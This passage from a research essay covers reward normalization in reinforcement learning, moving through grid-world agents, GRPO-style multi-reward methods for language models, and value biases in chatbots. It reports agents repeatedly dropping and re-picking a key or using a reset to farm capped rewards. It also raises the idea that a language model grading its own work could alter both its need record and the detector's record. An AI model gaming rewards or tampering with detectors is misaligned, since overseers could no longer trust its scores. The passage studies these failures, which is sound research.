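Normalization also made another failure possible in runs without the reset. Some agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again, because each pick-up relieved the need to grasp. At a growth rate of 1/40, 9 of 20 agents did this with normalization and none did without it. The habit became more common as needs grew faster, from none of 20 agents at 1/160 to 18 of 20 at 1/30. Agents with this habit did poorly because their other two needs rose almost to the maximum, and at a growth rate of 1/20 their average return was −0.94.

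For comparison, Metoyer also tried a fixed bonus for each pick-up or door opening, with no cap. All 20 agents exploited it even without normalization, picking up the key about 297 times per episode and earning a bonus of about 77. The cap removed the benefit of this kind of exploitation, but some learners still did it.

Even without normalization, the reset lowered the number of solved DoorKey runs from 20 to 0 at both growth rates. In Wang's experiments with language models, however, a bonus capped at 0.1 ruined training only when GRPO divided by the group's standard deviation. Division may make a capped reward more disruptive, but it wasn't necessary for the failure in DoorKey.

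Metoyer wrote down his predictions before each main round of experiments, though no outside service recorded when he fixed them. The results did not support 9 of his 23 hypotheses. He expected a penalty of 0.1 to be too low, with about 3 of 20 runs solved, but all 20 were. He also expected agents to repeat pick-ups in KeyCorridor, but by the end of training none did so persistently. Another hypothesis was that agents in DoorKey get stuck repeating pick-ups because they discover this behavior before they discover the goal. Starting them in the goal room early in training made no difference, and 10 of 20 still developed the habit.

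Needs that grow back did not make agents learn faster, contrary to the prediction that they would because waiting is penalized. Agents with growing needs took a median of about 312,000 steps to solve DoorKey for the first time, compared with 283,000 for agents whose needs never grew. The benefit of the needs seems to have come from rewarding the agent once for the key and once for the door, which a designer could do without homeostasis. A simple bonus for new views also worked better than the need to explore.

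### Beyond the grid worlds

The experiments show that a cap on reward is not enough to keep a learner on its task, but they are much weaker evidence about how often bounded rewards fail. Both tasks were tiny, and nearly every run used the same PPO settings apart from normalization. Metoyer didn't vary the setting that controls how strongly training encourages random behaviour, which could matter a great deal because the failed agents were close to random.

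The reset was also unusually easy to find. A random agent used it about every seven steps. If it had required a particular sequence of ten actions, a random agent would have produced that sequence about once in 280 million attempts, and this failure would have been very unlikely to start. A more capable agent might still find such a reset by planning. The cap would then be more useful, because it limits what the agent could gain, and an agent that planned well would also go on to do the task.

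A similar failure could in principle occur in language models that partly grade their own work. Metoyer raises this possibility for GRPO but has no data on it. The remedy may be harder to apply to these models. In DoorKey, the program automatically records and penalizes every reset. In other settings, a designer has to detect tampering before penalizing it, and an agent that can change the record of its needs may also be able to change the detector's record.

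## Do normalized agents keep the same priorities across tasks and over time?

An agent with several goals, like Metoyer's, needs an exchange rate that determines how much of one goal it will give up for another. Normalization can change this rate without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose a designer trains an assistant on the sum of a usefulness reward and a safety reward, which have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 across the assistant's answers. If answer A is 0.5 points more useful than answer B but 0.1 points less safe, A's raw sum is 0.4 points higher.

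If the designer divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them, A gains 0.5 for usefulness and loses 1 for safety, so B has the higher total. A point of safety now counts ten times as much as a point of usefulness. If the designer instead divides the sum by its standard deviation, a point of each still counts equally, and A still has the higher total.

The designer may or may not want the tenfold increase. The safety reward might vary little because the assistant is rarely unsafe, or because the designer deliberately kept it small. Dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect in both cases.

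The exchange rate also moves during training. Suppose the safety reward is −1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, while the standard deviation of usefulness stays at 1:

| Answers with a violation | Standard deviation of safety reward | Usefulness points that offset one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 100 |

As the assistant gets safer, training pushes it to give up more usefulness to avoid one further violation. If violations became common again, the penalty for each one would shrink, just when the designer would want it to stay the same.

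These figures apply when the designer measures the standard deviation over many answers, but GRPO measures it within a small group of attempts at one prompt. In a group of eight with one violation, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the violation offsets 3 points of usefulness however rare violations are overall. Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the size of the penalty, so to make safety matter more, the designer has to apply a weight after the division.

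Noise becomes a problem when graded safety scores vary very little. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the squared error of a normalized update. If the reward's standard deviation falls tenfold and the noise stays the same, this bound rises a hundredfold.

Normalizing the sum of the rewards keeps the ratio between them the same within each group, but not across groups. If all the answers to a prompt are equally useful, division enlarges their safety differences to full size, as it did with the small bonus for Wang's household agents.

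### One network for 57 games

Before GRPO, researchers dealt with a related problem when they trained one network on many tasks. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained a single agent to play 57 Atari games. To stop games with large or frequent rewards from dominating training, they gave each game its own value output, running mean and standard deviation, but used one policy for all the games.

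These are the median scores across games, with random play at 0% and human play at 100%:

| Rewards in training | Without Pop-Art | With Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Original | 0.3% | 107.0% |

A version with separate value outputs but no normalization did slightly worse than the ordinary agent, so the improvement came from the rescaling.

Pop-Art's output preservation kept each game's value estimates steady when its statistics changed. It did not keep the influence of each point steady, because the policy learned from

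(return − value)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation for that game. If σ rises from 10 to 1,000 as the agent improves, an extra point in that game has a hundredth of its former effect on the policy. For some games, the statistics did change by several orders of magnitude during training.

A change in the relative weight of rewards matters less in Atari than it would for an assistant. No action earns points in two games at once, so the games compete only for the network's capacity. An assistant's usefulness and safety often depend on the same answer, so changing their relative weight can change which answer training reinforces.

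### Several rewards for one answer

Without separate normalization, the reward that varies most can dominate the others. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that when rewards are uncorrelated and groups are very large, the correlation between each reward and GRPO's advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed rewards. In the assistant example, the correlation is 0.995 for usefulness and 0.10 for safety. Normalizing each reward separately makes both correlations 0.71.

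Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One English output scored 0.99 for readability. Another language model preferred the GRPO-trained model's translations to the original model's 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% when each reward was normalized separately.

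The best-known method of this kind is GDPO, from Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the chip company NVIDIA. It normalizes each reward within its group, adds the results, and then normalizes the total across the batch. One argument for it is that GRPO can lose information about how many goals an attempt satisfies. If one of two attempts earns nothing and the other satisfies one goal, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives them the same advantages if the better attempt satisfies two goals, whereas GDPO's advantages, before the batch normalization, are twice as large with two goals as with one.

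Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on calling software tools. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. Its outputs had the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. GDPO removes this difference in scale, so a designer who meant the wider range to give correctness priority would have to restore that priority with explicit weights.

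Explicit weights don't always work as intended either. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for correct answers and one for staying within the limit. The length goal was much easier to meet, and in training runs with a smaller model, accuracy fell at first while the model learned to write shorter answers. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the larger model exceeded the limit, but lowering it to 0.25 made a clear difference.

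Normalization may partly explain why GDPO was insensitive to the reward weights. If only one of 16 answers is too long, GDPO gives it a length advantage of −3.87 before weighting, while a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are correct gets −1 for correctness. Even with a length weight of 0.25, the long answer is penalized about as much as the wrong one. But GRPO was similarly insensitive to the weights, so it probably matters more that the length goal is easy to meet.

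Changing the reward itself worked better. In a second version, an answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. These are the results on AIME, a difficult maths competition:

| Length reward for | Method | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Correct short answers | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
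| Correct short answers | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The second version builds the priority into the reward, so a short wrong answer earns nothing regardless of the weights. After this change, lowering the length weight also had a more predictable effect.

*DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result for GDPO. With equal weights on accuracy and length, GDPO lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's average maths accuracy from 25.8% to 13.4%, while 97.8% of answers met the length limit. A version that kept separate normalization but dropped GDPO's final batch step reached 38.8%, almost the same as normalizing the summed reward (39.0%), so separate normalization alone doesn't explain the drop.

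### Methods that restore the ratio

DVAO, the alternative from Jiang and colleagues, normalizes each reward separately and then weights it in proportion to its standard deviation. They call these weights adaptive, but the standard deviations cancel. For two rewards with weights w₁ and w₂, the advantage is

(w₁(r₁ − mean₁) + w₂(r₂ − mean₂)) / (w₁σ₁ + w₂σ₂)

In the assistant example, this divides both rewards by 1.1, so one point of safety is again worth one point of usefulness. DVAO differs from normalizing the weighted sum only in its shared divisor, which is larger unless the rewards have a perfect positive correlation. DVAO reached 42.2% accuracy on the same maths test, with 99.9% of answers within the limit.

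*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also changes only the shared divisor, using the square root of the sum of all correlations between the rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. Two uncorrelated rewards give a divisor of √2, whatever their scales. If all the answers are equally useful, the divisor is 1, so a safety difference of 0.1 stays at 0.1 instead of growing to full size. The drawback is that the size of the update again depends on the units of reward.

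Hu and colleagues combined seven rewards for writing code, with a weight of 0.6 for passing all the tests and 0.05 for correct format. Their 7-billion-parameter model solved an average of 51.5% of problems across four benchmarks, compared with 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) also uses a shared divisor, because standardizing each reward separately would erase their relative scale.

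Other designers want the priorities to move. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, multiply each goal's weight by

(1 − s)^γ

where s is the average reward as a share of its possible range and γ sets the strength of the effect. When γ is 1, a goal that is 99% achieved keeps a hundredth of its original weight, while one that is half achieved keeps half. This frees the model to work on harder goals, and it improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 maths comparisons.

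This seems reasonable for a goal such as correct formatting, but for safety it would mean the weight is lowest when violations are rarest. If the violation rate fell from 10% to 1%, the weight would fall tenfold, and it would recover only after violations had returned. The paper acknowledges that nothing in the method requires the model to preserve its earlier gains.

### Whose priorities do the weights express?

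In these experiments, the researchers chose the weights and often made them equal. *C-MORAL* (2026), which uses GDPO to train a language model to improve molecules, gives every property a weight of 1 by default. When each reward is normalized separately, equal weights make one standard deviation of each reward equally important. Those standard deviations depend on how the current model behaves. The exchange rate between rewards therefore depends on the model's behavior as well as the designer's choices, and it can change with that behavior without anyone approving the change.

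A designer can state the trade-off more openly in raw units, such as how much usefulness one violation should offset. A shared divisor preserves that rate within each group, but this doesn't mean the rate is right or that users would agree with it.

### Language models that learn values from a prompt

Priorities can also depend on context even when a model's weights don't change. In *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2025) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B tasks like those in which people preferred the best 10-cent symbol to a more valuable €1 symbol. The models chose between slot machines in fixed pairs or groups of three, and saw the reward from every machine in the group after each choice. After 48 to 60 choices, they chose between the machines in every possible pair, without feedback.

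The researchers used five tasks and two kinds of prompt, with 30 runs for each combination, or 1,200 in total. Both prompts contained the full history of rewards. One listed the rewards neutrally, while the other also compared the rewards within each round:

| Prompt | Correct while learning | Correct in the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| With comparisons | 81.5% | 73.4% |

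The comparisons helped the models choose within the original groups but made them worse at choosing across groups.

The language models showed a human-like preference for locally good options. In one task with four pairs, a perfect agent would have picked the machine with the better local record in 62.5% of test choices. The models picked it 72.1% of the time with the neutral prompt and 92.6% when the prompt included comparisons. Their preference was significantly stronger than a perfect agent's in two of the five tasks with the neutral prompt and in four with comparisons. The fifth task had no test choices in which the locally better machine was worth less.

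GPT-4 Turbo made the most striking errors, in a version with only two pairs. The better machine in one pair paid $18 on average, and the worse machine in the other paid $21. Choosing between these two, GPT-4 Turbo picked the $21 machine in only 1 of 57 runs. Yet it was the most accurate of the four models in the main tests across groups, at 84.7%, so a model can be good at such choices overall and still make this error consistently.

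Hayes and colleagues fitted the choices with a learner that mixes actual and relative rewards. The average weight on relative reward was 0.11 with the neutral prompt and 0.26 with comparisons. Part of the preference may come from a tendency to repeat choices, because the fitted learning rates were about three times as high for outcomes that confirmed a model's earlier preference. A learner with unequal rates but no relative rewards reproduced only part of the preference.

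The researchers also tested Gemma 7B, a model with no training to follow instructions or chat. It picked the machine with the better local record 61% of the time with the neutral prompt and 91% with comparisons. A perfect agent would have picked it 62.5% of the time, so by this measure the bias appeared only with comparisons. Comparisons also raised the share of units in the last hidden layer that tracked relative value from 3% to 72%, while the share that tracked actual value fell from 19% to 2%.

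Unlike people in similar experiments, the language models were shown every past reward and could have worked out the averages. They may have failed to do so partly because the prompt told them not to explain their choices. *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) found the same bias in GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, and Hayes and colleagues report that asking the models to estimate each option's payoff before choosing almost eliminated it. The 2025 paper's experiments date from early 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models, many of which reason before they answer. The experiments also involved no reward training, so they can't show that normalizing rewards in training causes the same bias.

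### Keeping priorities steady

When statistics change during training, output preservation can keep the trade-off between usefulness and safety steady in an agent that adds up separate values for the two. This requires a separate output and set of statistics for each goal, and a last layer that can be adjusted to offset changes in scale. But GRPO has no value estimates to preserve, and even in multi-task Pop-Art the size of the policy updates still varied with σ. In such methods, the designer has to hold the ratio between the divisors constant to keep the trade-off steady.

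If an agent learned its values on different scales, output preservation would keep the mismatch. Training on a shared scale avoids it, but a goal whose reward varies little may then have almost no influence, as accuracy did in the translation experiment. Someone also has to choose the common unit, which is harder for usefulness and safety than for cents and euros because there is no natural way to convert one into the other. Values that an agent has already learned separately may need further training on choices that include both kinds of reward.

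A change of context after training matters most if the agent keeps learning. Suppose 1% of the assistant's answers contain violations when it is deployed, and it then moves to a setting where 10% do. With running statistics over many answers, the usefulness needed to offset one violation would fall from 10 points to 3.3. Freezing the statistics would keep it at 10, but much larger rewards in the new setting could then make learning unstable. Freezing also makes permanent whatever exchange rate applied at that moment.

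Freezing the statistics wouldn't help in the slot-machine task, because the language models' weights were already fixed. The available remedy is to give the models outcomes without comparisons and ask them to estimate each option's value before choosing. This takes more computation, and removing the comparisons makes the models less accurate within the original groups.

No study seems to have measured how any of these changes affects an agent's long-run goals. The training experiments measured scores and benchmark results, and the slot-machine experiments measured choices within a single prompt. Researchers could train two copies of a model on usefulness and safety, one with moving divisors and one with a fixed ratio, until both performed equally well. They could then offer both the same trade-offs in unfamiliar settings, and repeat the test after further training on an unrelated task. If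 the copies accepted different amounts of usefulness for the same risk, and the difference lasted, normalization would have changed more than the speed of learning.
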